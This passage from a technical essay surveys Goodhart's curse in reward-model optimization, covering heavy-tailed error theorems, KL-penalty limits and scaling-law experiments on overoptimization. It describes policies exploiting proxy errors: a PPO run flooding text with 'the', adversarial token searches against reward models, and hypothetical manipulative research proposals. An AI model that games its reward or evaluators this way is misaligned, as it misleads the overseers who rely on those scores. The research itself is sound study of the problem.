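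Worley is an exception, since his paper cites both the Arbital page and Manheim and Garrabrant. Machine-learning researchers usually cite Manheim and Garrabrant rather than the Arbital page. Leo Gao, John Schulman and Jacob Hilton do so in their 2022 experiments on reward models, and *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* (2023) credits Manheim and Garrabrant with elaborating Goodhart's idea. The reading list on the EA Forum's *Goodhart's Law* page recommends Garrabrant's second post and leaves out Yudkowsky's article.

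The meaning has shifted along with the citations. *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* uses "Goodharting" only for cases where optimizing the proxy improves behaviour at first but makes it worse past some threshold. Under that definition, regressional Goodhart with bell-curve errors doesn't count, because V keeps rising. The two 2025 papers that distinguish strong from weak forms also use the name "Goodhart's law", and *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* labels its cases "Goodhart-Strathern", after the anthropologist who wrote the popular version of the law. "Goodhart's curse" now appears mainly on LessWrong, in the copy of Yudkowsky's page and in a few posts such as Worley's.

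*When is Goodhart catastrophic?* quotes Yudkowsky's admission that nobody had convincingly written out the exact conditions for the curse, and claims progress towards them. A comment under the Arbital page also says "Drake Thomas and I believe we have made progress on this problem". Copies of the page omit the commenter's name, but it is probably Thomas Kwa, who wrote the 2023 post with Drake Thomas.

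The progress is limited to regressional Goodhart, as the post acknowledges. The post treats the error as noise independent of V, and one reader used smiles to explain why this is unrealistic. Smiles on human-looking faces normally indicate happy people, but in a world with far more lifeless copies of faces than real ones, they indicate nothing. The size of the error in this example depends on the world the optimizer has created, so a theory of independent noise doesn't give the condition Yudkowsky was looking for in his own example.

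## How the size of rare errors decides the outcome

In Garrabrant's counterexample on the Arbital page, where U and V follow correlated bell curves, the proxy keeps working no matter how hard anyone optimizes it. Changing the shape of the error distribution, but not the average size of the errors, can make the highest-scoring options nearly worthless.

### Errors that follow a bell curve

Write the proxy as U = V + X, where X is the error. Suppose that V and X are independent and that each follows a bell curve with mean 0, with standard deviations σ_V and σ_X. Let

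w = σ_V² / (σ_V² + σ_X²)

and consider the quantity V − wU. Its covariance with U is σ_V² − w(σ_V² + σ_X²), which is zero. When quantities jointly follow bell curves, zero covariance implies independence, so the average of V − wU is 0 whatever the value of U. It follows that

E[V | U = t] = wt

This is Smith and Winkler's correction with a prior mean of 0. If V and the error have the same standard deviation, an option with U = 5 has an expected V of 2.5, and one with U = 10 has an expected V of 5. If the error's standard deviation is three times that of V, the option with U = 10 has an expected V of only 1. U is then a poor proxy, but expected V still rises with U, so stopping at a lower score never improves the expected outcome.

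### Light and heavy tails

The upper tail of a distribution describes how quickly large values become rare. An error X is heavy-tailed if the probability P(X > x) shrinks more slowly than e^(−sx) for every positive s. Otherwise it is light-tailed. Bell curves have very light tails, and financial returns are a standard example of heavy ones.

For a heavy-tailed case to set beside the normal one, let the error have the density

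f(x) = 2 / (π(1 + x²)²)

which has mean 0 and standard deviation 1, like the standard bell curve. (It is a rescaled Student's t distribution with three degrees of freedom.) An error drawn from the bell curve exceeds 10 about once in 10²³ draws. An error with this density exceeds 10 about once in 4,800 draws and 20 about once in 38,000, so doubling a large error makes it only about eight times rarer.

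The table shows the average V at each proxy score when V follows a standard bell curve and the error is independent of it.

| Proxy score U | Average V with bell-curve error | Average V with heavy-tailed error |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.67 |
| 2 | 1.00 | 1.24 |
| 3 | 1.50 | 1.51 |
| 4 | 2.00 | 1.34 |
| 5 | 2.50 | 1.00 |
| 6 | 3.00 | 0.77 |
| 10 | 5.00 | 0.42 |
| 20 | 10.00 | 0.20 |

Up to a score of 3, the heavy-tailed proxy is at least as good as the other, because most of its errors are smaller. About one option in 60 scores 3 or more in either case, so someone who compared a few dozen options would see nothing wrong. Beyond that point a higher score means a lower V. With heavy-tailed errors, one option in about 4,500 scores 10 or more, which puts such scores well within reach of best-of-N sampling. (With bell-curve errors, about one in a trillion does.)

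### Why the gains disappear

An option can reach a score of 10 with a V of 5 and an error of 5, or with an ordinary V of 0 and an error of 10. With bell-curve errors, the first combination is about 70 billion times more likely, because very large values of either are so rare that two moderate values are the most likely way to reach 10. With the heavy-tailed error, the second combination is nearly 18,000 times more likely. *When is Goodhart catastrophic?* illustrates this as a change in the shape of the contours of equal probability, which happens when the tails decay exponentially.

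In the formal argument, the chooser accepts every option with U ≥ t, so an option with true value v passes with probability P(X ≥ t − v). With bell-curve errors and a threshold of 10, an option worth 2 is about 80 million times as likely to pass as one worth 0. With the heavy-tailed error the ratio is only 1.9, and at a threshold of 100 it falls to 1.06. When heavy-tailed error has to supply nearly all of the score, the difference in true value hardly affects which options pass. Those that pass are then close to a random sample of all options, so their average V is close to the average without selection.

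*Catastrophic Regressional Goodhart* (2023), the technical sequel to that post, proves this under three conditions besides independence:

- V has a finite mean.
- X is subexponential, which is slightly stronger than heavy-tailed. It means that when the sum of two independent errors is very large, one of them almost certainly accounts for nearly all of it.
- V has a sufficiently lighter tail than X, so that t^p · P(V > t) / P(X > t) goes to zero for some p greater than 1.

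The average V among options with U ≥ t then returns to its unselected level as t grows. The sequel also proves a converse. If P(X > t + 1) / P(X > t) goes to zero, as it does for a bell curve, and V has a finite mean and no upper limit, then the average V grows without limit, even if V is heavy-tailed. When X and V are both heavy-tailed, strong selection raises only the one with the much heavier tail, so a proxy with heavy-tailed errors can still be excellent if the value it measures has a much heavier tail than the errors do.

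*Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) includes both results as Theorems 5 and 6. It also reports simulations of best-of-N selection with up to 65,536 options. V had a standard deviation of 2, and in most cases the error had a standard deviation of only 1. With bell-curve errors, V kept rising as the number of options grew. With lognormal or Student's t errors, V rose and then declined, and in five of the six cases the decline began somewhere between a hundred and a thousand options. With errors from the Lévy distribution, whose tail is so heavy that its variance is infinite, V never rose noticeably.

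### Why "catastrophic" means no gain

Kwa and colleagues use "catastrophic Goodhart" for cases where the proxy rises without limit while V ends up no higher than it would without optimization. A reader of *When is Goodhart catastrophic?* objected to the word "catastrophic", arguing that a result as good as the average option is not a catastrophe.

*Catastrophic Regressional Goodhart* shows that if the error is independent of V, selecting for high U never does worse on average than choosing at random, whatever the tails look like. Because of independence, fixing the error at some value x leaves the distribution of V unchanged. Accepting options with U ≥ t then means accepting those with V ≥ t − x, and discarding the options with the lowest V cannot reduce the average V. This is true for every x, so it is true overall. Of the three claims made about Goodhart's curse, independent errors can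 therefore produce disappointment and no gain, but not harm.

Further optimization can still lower V. El-Mahdi El-Mhamdi and Lê-Nguyên Hoang call this the strong case in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, and distinguish it from a weak case, in which further optimization is useless.

The weak case arises when the error is exponentially distributed, which is on the border between light and heavy tails. Suppose V is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1, and the error is exponential with an average of 0.1. As the threshold on U rises to 1, the average V climbs to 0.90, and it stays there at any higher threshold. This is because the exponential distribution is memoryless, meaning that once the error exceeds some level, its chance of exceeding that level by a given further amount is the same whatever the level. Raising the threshold beyond 1 therefore cuts the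 number of good and bad options by the same proportion.

The strong case needs a heavier tail. With a power law, where the density falls as x^(−β), errors above some large amount exceed it on average by a fixed fraction of that amount. Suppose β is 3.5 and the threshold is 3. An option with V = 1 needs an error of at least 2 to pass, and its average score if it passes is about 4.3. An option with V = 0 needs an error of at least 3, and its average score if it passes is 5. The worse options that pass therefore tend to score higher, and raising the threshold removes the better ones first. In this setting the average V rises, falls sharply and ends at 0.5, where it began.

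El-Mhamdi and Hoang derive a rule of thumb from this. If U and V have a correlation of 0.9, it may be counterproductive to select fewer than about the top half of candidates. With a correlation of 0.99 the limit is about 14 per cent, and safely selecting the top 1 per cent would require a correlation of 0.99995. The rule depends heavily on V having a ceiling, since candidates who are all near the ceiling can differ only in their errors. In one of their calculations, where V also followed a power law but with a lighter tail than the error's, tighter selection became counterproductive only around the top one in four million.

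They also tried lognormal errors, for which they had no proof. Their computer calculations showed V rising, falling and then rising again to a new high, but they doubted that the numbers were reliable. Even if the second rise is real, the 2023 theorem implies that the average V eventually goes back to 0.5, because lognormal errors are subexponential and V is bounded here.

### What a limit on KL divergence can and cannot do

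Developers who train a language model against a reward model usually subtract a penalty for moving away from the original policy. The policy π then maximizes

E[U] − β · KL(π ‖ π₀)

where β sets the strength of the penalty. The hope is that the reward model is accurate for the kind of answers the original policy gives, so that a policy which stays close won't exploit its errors. Kwa and colleagues show that heavy tails can defeat this.

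Their Theorem 1 says that if scores under the original policy are heavy-tailed, then for any target M, however high, and any divergence budget, however small, some policy has an average score above M and stays within the budget. The construction is simple. Choose a high threshold t and shift a little probability onto the answers that score above it, leaving everything else in proportion. If those answers receive a total probability of c/t, they add at least about c to the average score. The divergence this costs is roughly

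(c/t) · log( (c/t) / P(U > t) )

With heavy tails, log(1/P(U > t)) grows more slowly than t, so the cost goes to zero as t increases. In the table, the scores have the same heavy-tailed density as before, and c = 10.

| Threshold t | Share of answers scoring above t | KL divergence in nats | Average score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1% | 0.17 | 15 |
| 100,000 | 0.01% | 0.0026 | 15 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.001% | 0.0003 | 15 |

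If the scores followed a bell curve with the same standard deviation, raising the average to 15 would require a divergence of at least 112.5 nats. This is an instance of their Theorem 2, under which the average of a light-tailed quantity can move only a limited distance within a given divergence, and hardly at all when the divergence is tiny.

The same theorem limits how much V can change. If V follows a bell curve, a policy at 0.0003 nats can raise or lower its average by at most about 0.025 standard deviations, even if the error depends on V. A policy like the one in the last row of the table therefore gets a huge proxy reward but is about as useful as the original. A tight limit on KL divergence protects against harm here, but only because the bell curve makes very bad answers so rare. If losses were heavy-tailed, Theorem 1 would also apply to them, and a policy could be disastrous on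 average while staying extremely close to the original.

Theorem 3 extends the result from abstract distributions to language models. A language model writes an answer one word fragment at a time, and the reward depends only on the finished text, so any redistribution of probability over finished answers corresponds to some policy.

Light tails reverse the conclusion. By Theorem 4, if V and the error are independent and light-tailed and V has no upper limit, then the best policy under a KL penalty reaches any level of V as β goes to zero. The best policy multiplies the original probability of each answer by a factor proportional to e^(U/β). When V and the error both follow standard bell curves, this raises the average V by 1/β at a cost of 1/β² nats. So a β of 1 buys 1 unit of V for 1 nat, and a β of 0.1 buys 10 units for 100 nats. (The theorem needs tails lighter than exponential. With exponential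 tails, no best policy exists once β is small enough, because the average score can rise faster than the penalty.)

Theorem 1 proves only that bad policies exist, not that training finds them. Kwa and colleagues think ordinary training with a fixed penalty would more likely raise both the reward and the divergence, which might still increase V. They are more worried about the common practice of holding the divergence at a fixed target during training. In their sketch, a policy can vary the quality of its ordinary answers, how often it gives an answer with an enormous error, and the size of that error. Once the reward is already large, the policy can gain more reward by making the rare errors bigger and letting the quality slip, because quality uses up divergence that could go towards the errors. They think this is likely but have not proven it.

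They did produce the effect artificially. They took a reward model based on Pythia 1B, a small open language model, and treated its score as V. They made U by adding a heavy-tailed bonus that depended on how often an answer contained "the". They then trained a copy of Pythia with PPO, a standard reinforcement-learning algorithm, adjusting the penalty to hold the KL divergence near 0.5. Midway through training, the answers were reasonable but used "the" more than usual. Later the proxy reward passed a billion and the text filled with the word. They point out that limiting the size of the rewards would have prevented this, so the run shows that the mechanism can work in practice, but not that it is common.

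Best-of-N sampling can't use the trick in Theorem 1, because finding a one-in-a-billion answer takes about a billion samples. In *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) consider scores whose tails fall roughly as e^(−x^θ), where a θ below 1 means heavy tails. They prove that the highest of N scores then grows no faster than (log N)^(1/θ), so the proxy can't grow arbitrarily large at a fixed N. But this limits only the proxy, and V can still fall back to its average under best-of-N, as it did in the simulations by Kwa and colleagues.

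### Whether real reward models have heavy tails

Kwa and colleagues tested two open reward models, one based on Pythia 1.4B and one called Starling 7B-alpha. They used each to score 30,000 sequences of 1,024 random word fragments. They also had Llama 2 7B-chat, a chatbot from Meta, write 16,000 short texts, which they scored with Starling.

The Pythia model's scores on random text and Starling's scores on Llama's text both looked approximately normal. Starling's scores on random text were ambiguous, with one outlier that might indicate a heavy tail. Kwa and colleagues give more weight to the results on Llama's text, which is reasonable because chatbot training doesn't start from random output.

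A sample of 16,000 is unlikely to include events much rarer than one in 16,000, so they also searched directly for text that Starling rates highly. Their method, which other researchers had developed to get chatbots past their safety training, changes word fragments step by step to raise the score. The best text scored 2.24, against an average of 0.33 for Llama, but Llama's probability of writing it was only about e^(−1,340). A policy that gave this answer 1 per cent of the time and otherwise behaved like Llama would be 13.35 nats away from Llama, about as far as a policy that keeps the best of 1.7 million answers. Its average score would be only about 0.02 higher than Llama's. Exploiting such text therefore raises the average score very little for a large KL penalty, the opposite of what Theorem 1 requires.

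This evidence is fairly good for those two models but indirect, because the tests measured the tail of U, while the theorems about V depend on the tail of the error. A light-tailed U makes a heavy-tailed error unlikely, since V would then have to cancel the largest errors almost exactly. The search also covered a tiny part of the possible texts, and Kwa and colleagues say a stronger method might find worse cases.

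Measurements of newer reward models are scarce. Zhang and colleagues report that widely used open reward models often look approximately light-tailed on familiar prompts, so for their main experiments they had to make the tails heavy by raising the size of each score to the sixth, eighth or tenth power while keeping its sign. This leaves the ranking of answers unchanged, so best-of-N would pick the same answers. But when they trained on the stretched scores with a KL penalty, the score from a second, stronger reward model that stood in for V rose and then collapsed. Stretching a reward's scale can therefore be enough to give it heavy tails, which may harm one way of optimizing without affecting another.

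Their other experiment produced a heavier tail without stretching the scores. They trained a small model to attack Skywork-Reward-V2, a more recent reward model, by feeding it word fragments that didn't have to form meaningful text. The reward model was not given the prompt. With an ordinary KL penalty, the upper tail of the resulting scores was heavier than a bell curve's, and the score from a separate reward model rose and then fell. Having a tail heavier than a bell curve's is a much weaker property than being heavy-tailed, since an exponential distribution has it too. The scores also came from a policy trained to find extreme cases, whereas Theorem 1 concerns the scores of the policy before training. The experiment suggests that a search that isn't limited to ordinary language can find errors that sampling from a chatbot would not reveal.

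### Errors that depend on the value

Under Theorem 4, V should keep rising as training continues if the reward model's errors are light-tailed and independent of V. Yet in Gao, Schulman and Hilton's 2022 experiments, the gold reward model's score eventually fell. Kwa and colleagues think the independence assumption fails. A policy may learn to produce large errors through features of the text that people dislike, such as flattery or padding, so that the answers with the largest errors are also worse than average. They allow that OpenAI's reward models, unlike the open ones, might instead have had heavy-tailed errors.

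It is tempting to replace independence with some weaker condition, for instance that the proxy is unbiased at every level of V and its errors are always light-tailed. Kwa and colleagues give an example in which this fails. V follows a standard bell curve. Options with V between −1 and 1 have normal errors with variance 4, and all other options have no error. The very highest scores then come almost entirely from the noisy options, so V never gets past 1. (The paper gives the limit as 0, but selection also favours the better options among the noisy ones, which pushes the average to the top of the range.)

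Selection does harm in this example if the noisy options are instead those with V between −3 and −2, with the same errors. Among options that score at least 4, roughly one in 20,000, the average V is about 1.9, because most of them really are that good. Among options that score at least 5, roughly one in 300,000, the average is about −1.6, compared with 0 without selection, and it approaches −2 as the threshold rises. No distribution here is heavy-tailed, and the proxy is right on average for options of every quality. Selecting on it does harm because the options it measures inaccurately are also bad, as in Yudkowsky's example of the ten actions.

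El-Mhamdi and Hoang prove a more extreme version, which they call infinite Goodhart. The error again averages zero at every level of V, and its variance is also constant. Only its tail changes, becoming slightly heavier as V gets worse. In their example V has no lower limit, and its average under strong selection goes to minus infinity. Their other theorems assume that the error is independent of V, and there selection may be wasted but never takes V below its starting point. The unlimited loss therefore comes from the dependence between the error and V. A developer who checked only the average and variance of the errors would not detect this risk.

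El-Mhamdi and Hoang also simulated an algorithm that recommends content to a user whose taste drifts towards whatever they have already seen. The proxy predicts the user's satisfaction correctly except that it underestimates how strongly their taste drifts. Across 100,000 settings of the algorithm, the correlation between the proxy and the true score was 0.8. The best setting had a true score of 56,539. The setting that ranked first by proxy had a proxy score of 61,099 and a true score of 986. This enormous error arose because the algorithm changed the user's taste more than the proxy predicted, not because of chance errors in measurement.

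Real proxies for complicated plans probably have dependent errors too. *When is Goodhart catastrophic?* uses the example of selecting AI-written research proposals by human rating, and acknowledges that ambitious proposals are likely to vary more in quality and be harder to judge. The reader who used smiles to object to the post's assumption of independence expected that assumption to fail completely for proposals containing superhumanly clever manipulation. Dependence can also help, because, as the post notes, some very good work is easier to check, such as a mathematical proof written for a computer to verify.

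Yudkowsky's question about exact conditions therefore has a good answer for independent errors, where the outcome of very strong selection depends mainly on how the tail of the error compares with the tail of V. There is no comparable theorem for dependent errors. The outcome then depends on how good the options with the largest errors are, which a designer can't work out from the distribution of proxy scores. Someone has to judge the highest-scoring options by a standard other than the proxy.

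## What experiments on reward models measured

In *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020), Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues at OpenAI trained language models to summarize Reddit posts. Their proxy was a reward model trained on people's choices between summaries. They optimized a series of policies against an early version of this reward model, using progressively weaker KL penalties, and paid labelers to compare each policy's summaries with summaries the posters had written.

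Light optimization improved the summaries. With heavier optimization, the labelers' preference fell increasingly short of the reward model's prediction, and eventually the two were anti-correlated, so that summaries with higher scores were worse. Stiennon and colleagues also picked the best of N summaries by ROUGE, an older automatic measure that counts the words a summary shares with a reference summary. Quality peaked sooner and at a much lower level than with their reward models.

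Fitting an equation to such a curve takes many points, and each point requires many human judgments. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022), Gao, Schulman and Hilton replaced the human judges with a model, which let them make the first systematic measurements.

### A model in place of people

Gao and colleagues used a gold reward model as their stand-in for V. It had 6 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a network), and OpenAI had earlier trained it on human comparisons. A smaller language model answered a wide range of written instructions. The researchers paired its answers and always labeled the one with the higher gold score as preferred. They kept a tenth of the resulting 100,000 comparisons for testing and used the rest to train proxy reward models with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters. They then optimized the language model against each proxy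 and scored the results with the gold model.

One example is the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?" The table lists the answer that a proxy with 12 million parameters ranked highest as the number of answers to choose from increased.

| Answers compared | Highest-ranked answer | Proxy score | Gold score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A ramble about mussels and clams | −0.19 | −0.52 |
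| 10 | A sponge | 0.23 | 0.48 |
| 30 | Something used for stirring liquid | 0.65 | −0.15 |
| 100 | A tornado | 0.90 | −0.34 |
| 3,000 | A bore hole drilled into rock | 0.90 | 0.27 |
| 30,000 | A pothole that damages passing vehicles | 0.95 | 0.55 |

The proxy ranked the right answer highest among the first ten but then ranked worse answers above it. Results for single questions are erratic like this, and the trend is smooth only when averaged over many questions. The last row also shows a weakness of the design, because the gold model scored the pothole above the sponge.

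### The fitted curves

Let d be the square root of the KL divergence between the optimized policy and the original one, and let R be the average gold score, with the original policy's average set to 0. Gao and colleagues found that these equations fitted their data well:

R(d) = d(α − βd) for best-of-N

R(d) = d(α − β log d) for reinforcement learning

They estimated α and β separately for the two methods. In the best-of-N equation, α is the gold score's initial rate of increase, and β determines how soon the score starts to fall.

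The slope of the best-of-N curve is α − 2βd, so the curve peaks at d = α/(2β), where the gold score is α²/(4β). (A caption in the paper gives α/(2β) as the maximum score, but that is the distance at which the maximum occurs.) The gold score returns to its starting value at d = α/β, which is twice the distance of the peak and therefore four times the KL divergence.

The decline can be gentle, for example when α is 1 and β is 0.2, with the gold score in standard deviations. These values are invented for illustration.

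| Answers compared (N) | KL divergence in nats | Average gold score |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.4 | 0.90 |
| 100 | 3.6 | 1.18 |
| 1,400 | 6.2 | 1.25 (the peak) |
| 60,000 | 10.0 | 1.16 |
| 200 billion | 25 | 0 |

Increasing the number of answers from 1,400 to 60,000 loses only 7 per cent of the gain, and losing all of it would take a search too large for anyone to run. With a worse proxy, the gain peaks earlier, and a feasible search can go well past the peak.

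The reinforcement-learning curve peaks at d = e^(α/β − 1), where the gold score is βd. It then falls more slowly than the best-of-N curve. At twice its peak distance, the reinforcement-learning curve is still at 61 per cent of its maximum, while the best-of-N curve is back to zero at twice its own. The reinforcement-learning curve reaches zero at about 2.7 times its peak distance, or 7.4 times the divergence at its peak.

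Gao and colleagues chose both equations because they fitted the data, without a theory that predicted them. The second is certainly wrong close to the starting point, where its slope is infinite. But they chose the best-of-N equation using data only up to N = 1,000 (about 6 nats), and it then correctly predicted the gold scores up to N = 60,000 (about 10 nats).

### What changes the curves

Larger proxies gave higher gold scores. For best-of-N, both α and β changed smoothly with the logarithm of the proxy's size. For reinforcement learning, a single α fit every size, and only β changed, falling as the proxy grew. This let Gao and colleagues predict the peak gold score for a proxy of a given size.

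More comparisons helped too, but with fewer than about 2,000, proxies of every size were hardly better than guessing. Adding new comparisons helped much more than repeating old ones. On the usual measure of prediction error, where guessing scores 0.693, proxies trained once on 2,000 comparisons scored 0.686. Training four times on the same 2,000 lowered the error only to 0.684, while training once on 8,000 different comparisons lowered it to 0.655.

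The size of the language model being optimized mattered less than Gao and colleagues had expected. A model with 6 billion parameters gave better answers at the start than one with 1.2 billion, so it gained less from optimization. But both peaked at almost the same KL divergence, with almost the same gap between proxy score and gold score. The researchers tried only these two sizes, so they could easily have missed a trend.

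In their set-up, a KL penalty let the policy reach a higher proxy score at a given divergence but did not change the gold score at that divergence. The penalty therefore had the same effect on the gold score as stopping the training sooner. They warn that this finding may depend heavily on the training settings, and they ran all their other reinforcement learning without a penalty.

Reinforcement learning required far more KL divergence than best-of-N to produce the same improvement or the same decline. When Gao and colleagues plotted gold score against proxy score instead, the two methods looked much more alike, although reinforcement learning peaked somewhat higher. The proxy score is probably the better measure of optimization pressure for comparing methods, since both methods optimize it directly.

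### Which mechanism bends the curve

Gao and colleagues interpret their equations using Garrabrant's four mechanisms. If the gold scores and the noise were independent and each followed a bell curve, the average gold score would stay a fixed fraction of the proxy score. The proxy score rises roughly in proportion to d, so the gold score would also rise in a straight line, but with a smaller slope. They therefore attribute the difference between the two slopes to regressional Goodhart.

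A straight line never turns down, so something else must account for β. Gao, Schulman and Hilton expect it to be mostly extremal Goodhart. For example, longer answers may have been better in all the comparisons the proxy was trained on, and the proxy may keep rewarding length well past the point where it helps. They think causal Goodhart would look much like regressional Goodhart in these experiments, and that the models were too weak for adversarial Goodhart.

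This is plausible, but the curves alone can't establish it. Kwa and colleagues showed in simulations that independent errors with heavy tails also make V rise and then fall. Light-tailed errors can do the same if they are largest among bad options. Gao and colleagues accept that noise of a different shape could explain the decline, and they didn't measure the errors directly.

The curves could rule out independent errors as the explanation. Such errors can't take V below its unselected average, so a gold score reliably below zero would mean that the errors depended on V or that training had damaged the policy in some other way. A decline that stays above zero is compatible with all the explanations.

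The dependence is easier to study on problems with checkable answers, because V is then whether the answer is correct, which can be judged without a model. *Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems* (2026) treats best-of-N as a competition between the highest-scoring correct answers and the highest-scoring incorrect ones. It finds that when scores follow a bell curve, selection can lower accuracy if the scores of incorrect answers vary widely.

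Suppose half the answers are correct. Correct answers have an average score of 1 with a standard deviation of 1, and incorrect answers have an average of 0 with a standard deviation of 2. Among answers that score above 1, 62 per cent are correct. The share falls to 50 per cent above 2 and 6 per cent above 4. About one answer in 80 scores above 4, so picking the highest-scoring of a few hundred would do far worse than picking at random, even though the reward model scores correct answers higher on average. In the paper's experiments, this kind of competition between correct and incorrect answers for the highest scores explained when best-of-N kept improving and when it backfired.

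The experiments by Gao and colleagues support the part of Yudkowsky's claim about upward divergence. When they put proxy and gold scores on a common scale, the gap widened as optimization increased. But in their equations, optimization raises the gold score over a long stretch, and the score returns to its starting value only when the KL divergence from the initial policy is several times what it was at the peak. This is much milder than the disasters Yudkowsky had in mind, though he was writing about far more powerful optimizers.

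### The same rise and fall without a reward model

Many developers now skip the separate reward model. In direct preference optimization, or DPO, they train the language model on the comparisons themselves. The method starts from the best policy under a KL penalty, which is proportional to π₀(x) · e^(U(x)/β), where β is again the strength of the penalty. Solving for U gives

U(x) = β log( π(x) / π₀(x) ) + a constant

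The constant is the same for every answer to a given question, so it doesn't affect the predicted preferences. Training can adjust π until those predictions match people's choices. The language model contains an implicit proxy, but nothing searches for answers that this proxy scores highly, so it isn't obvious that Goodhart's curse should apply.

In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024) tested DPO and two related methods, IPO and SLiC. They trained Pythia models with 1 billion, 2.8 billion and 6.9 billion parameters to summarize Reddit posts, using seven penalty strengths. V was the share of the models' summaries that GPT-4 preferred to the human-written ones.

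With all three methods, quality rose and then fell as the divergence increased. When the penalty was weak, quality usually peaked a quarter of the way through the training data. Quality declined almost at once for the smallest models, but little or not at all for the largest model trained with IPO. The decline persisted after correcting for length, so the models were not merely learning to write longer summaries.

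The reinforcement-learning equation from 2022 also fitted these results, with about half the error of a quadratic in the KL divergence. But a quadratic in d, which is essentially the best-of-N equation, fitted about as well as the reinforcement-learning one. The data therefore show a hump but are not enough to tell which of these two equations describes it better.

Rafailov and colleagues suspect a different cause from the one Gao and colleagues proposed. Suppose a question has only three possible answers, A, B and C, and the original policy gives A and B equally often. The data contain two comparisons of A and B, and A is preferred in one and B in the other. DPO's training objective then requires only that A and B remain equally likely. A policy that gives each half the time satisfies it, but so does one that almost always gives C, which nobody has judged. Real comparisons cover a tiny fraction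 of possible answers, so training can shift probability to unseen answers without penalty.

They confirmed in a small artificial problem that all three methods move probability to sequences missing from the data. This doesn't prove that the same shift caused the decline in the summaries. But if it did, two different processes produce almost the same curve, which is another reason not to infer the mechanism from the curve's shape.

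### How much more data helps

Gao and colleagues found no neat formula for the effect of data. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias propose one in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization* (2026), based on an experiment with much newer models. Their gold model had 70 billion parameters, and the proxies were Qwen models with 0.6 billion, 1.7 billion and 4 billion. They trained each proxy on between 600 and 300,000 comparisons and tested it on 128 new questions with 8,192 answers each. For every proxy, they recorded the highest average gold score reached at any amount of optimization.

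This peak gain closely followed

peak gain = a + b√(log M)

where M is the number of comparisons and a and b are fitted constants. They tried best-of-N and an idealized form of reinforcement learning that gives more weight to answers with higher proxy scores. They also tried noisy labels, which reversed about a third of the preferences. Across ten combinations of proxy size, noise and method, the formula explained between 95 and 99 per cent of the variation in the peak (the R² statistic).

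The logarithm and the square root together make the growth very slow. A 500-fold increase in comparisons, from 600 to 300,000, raises √(log M) from 2.53 to 3.55, or about 40 per cent. The percentage rise in the gain may differ because of the constant a. Whatever the constants, another 500-fold increase, to 150 million comparisons, would add only about three-quarters as much gain as the first. Matching the first improvement would take a further increase of about 4,000-fold.

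There is strong evidence that the gain grows slowly, since formulas in which it grows with M or √M fitted much worse. The evidence that it grows with √(log M) rather than log M is weaker. Between 600 and 300,000 comparisons, √(log M) is nearly a straight line in log M, and the two never differ by more than about 4 per cent of the total rise. Aouad and colleagues could not distinguish them statistically with the smallest proxy, and log M fitted slightly better with noisy labels. In tests with noiseless labels, √(log M) fitted better for the larger proxies.

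Increasing M added questions as well as comparisons. Aouad and colleagues always used 300 comparisons per question, so the smallest data set covered only two questions and the largest covered a thousand. A developer who collected more comparisons on the same questions might get a different curve.

Their theoretical argument for the formula treats possible answers as independent draws from a bell curve with standard deviation σ. M comparisons involve at most 2M answers. If a share p of all answers is relevant to any given question, the data provide information about roughly 2pM relevant answers. The best of n such draws is about σ√(2 log n) above average, as in the optimizer's curse. A KL divergence of K also limits the improvement, to σ√(2K). Together these give

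gain ≤ σ√( 2 · min( K, log(1 + 2pM) ) )

and Aouad and colleagues prove that a well-chosen set of comparisons can come within a constant factor of this limit. They conclude that the divergence budget K should grow like log(pM). For best-of-N, whose divergence is about log N − 1, this means that the number of answers worth comparing grows in proportion to the amount of data.

They compare reward optimization to choosing among independent normal variables with noisy feedback. This is close to the simplest case of the optimizer's curse, except that the options' true values differ, so a wider search can find better options if the comparisons are informative enough to identify them.

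The theory explains why the gain levels off but not why it later falls. The proof assumes that the proxy is the average gold score given all the comparisons. This is equivalent to the Bayesian correction with a perfect prior, so optimizing the proxy causes neither disappointment on average nor a decline in the gain. The gain did decline in some runs with real proxies, so those proxies must have had errors that the model leaves out.

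The theory also matches the experiment less closely than the fit suggests. In the theory, a policy learns nothing about an answer that is missing from the comparisons. All the test questions were new, so the proxies could improve only by generalizing from other questions. The theory represents that generalization with a single number, p. The formula fitted even though the gold scores didn't follow bell curves exactly. A developer would also have trouble finding the peak, because Aouad and colleagues located it with the gold score, and a developer who could compute V would not need a proxy.

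### What a gold model leaves out

In Yudkowsky's argument about an AI that is unsure of its goal, the gap between U and V has two parts, U − T and T − V. In these experiments the proxy learns to predict the gold model's preferences, so the gold model is T and the experiments measure U − T. Gao and colleagues say their main limitation is that they don't capture T − V, the mismatch between the labels and what people actually want. If the gold model wrongly prefers confident answers, the proxy will learn to do the same, and the resulting confidence will raise the gold score.

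Later researchers have mostly kept the design. *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (2025) uses a 7-billion-parameter gold model and justifies it on the grounds that the proxies are much smaller. The size gap imitates a case where people's preferences are too complicated for the reward model to learn fully, but it doesn't show how well the gold model represents those preferences.

Some researchers have measured how often reward models agree with people on ordinary answers. The gold model in *Mitigating Reward Over-optimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms with Importance Sampling* (2025) agrees with human choices 75 per cent of the time. In *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025), three recent reward models agree with people in 71 to 81 per cent of cases. These figures are better than they look, since the researchers in the 2020 summarization study agreed with each other only 73 per cent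 of the time. But the figures don't establish how accurate the gold models are on the strange answers that heavy optimization produces.

Dubois, Li and colleagues (2023) compared human and simulated judges in *AlpacaFarm*. They collected human preferences between answers to 10,000 instructions, trained a reward model on them, and optimized a 7-billion-parameter language model against it. Crowdworkers then compared the optimized model's answers with those of an older OpenAI model. As optimization increased, the share of the optimized model's answers that they preferred rose and then fell, so the pattern doesn't depend on using a model as V.

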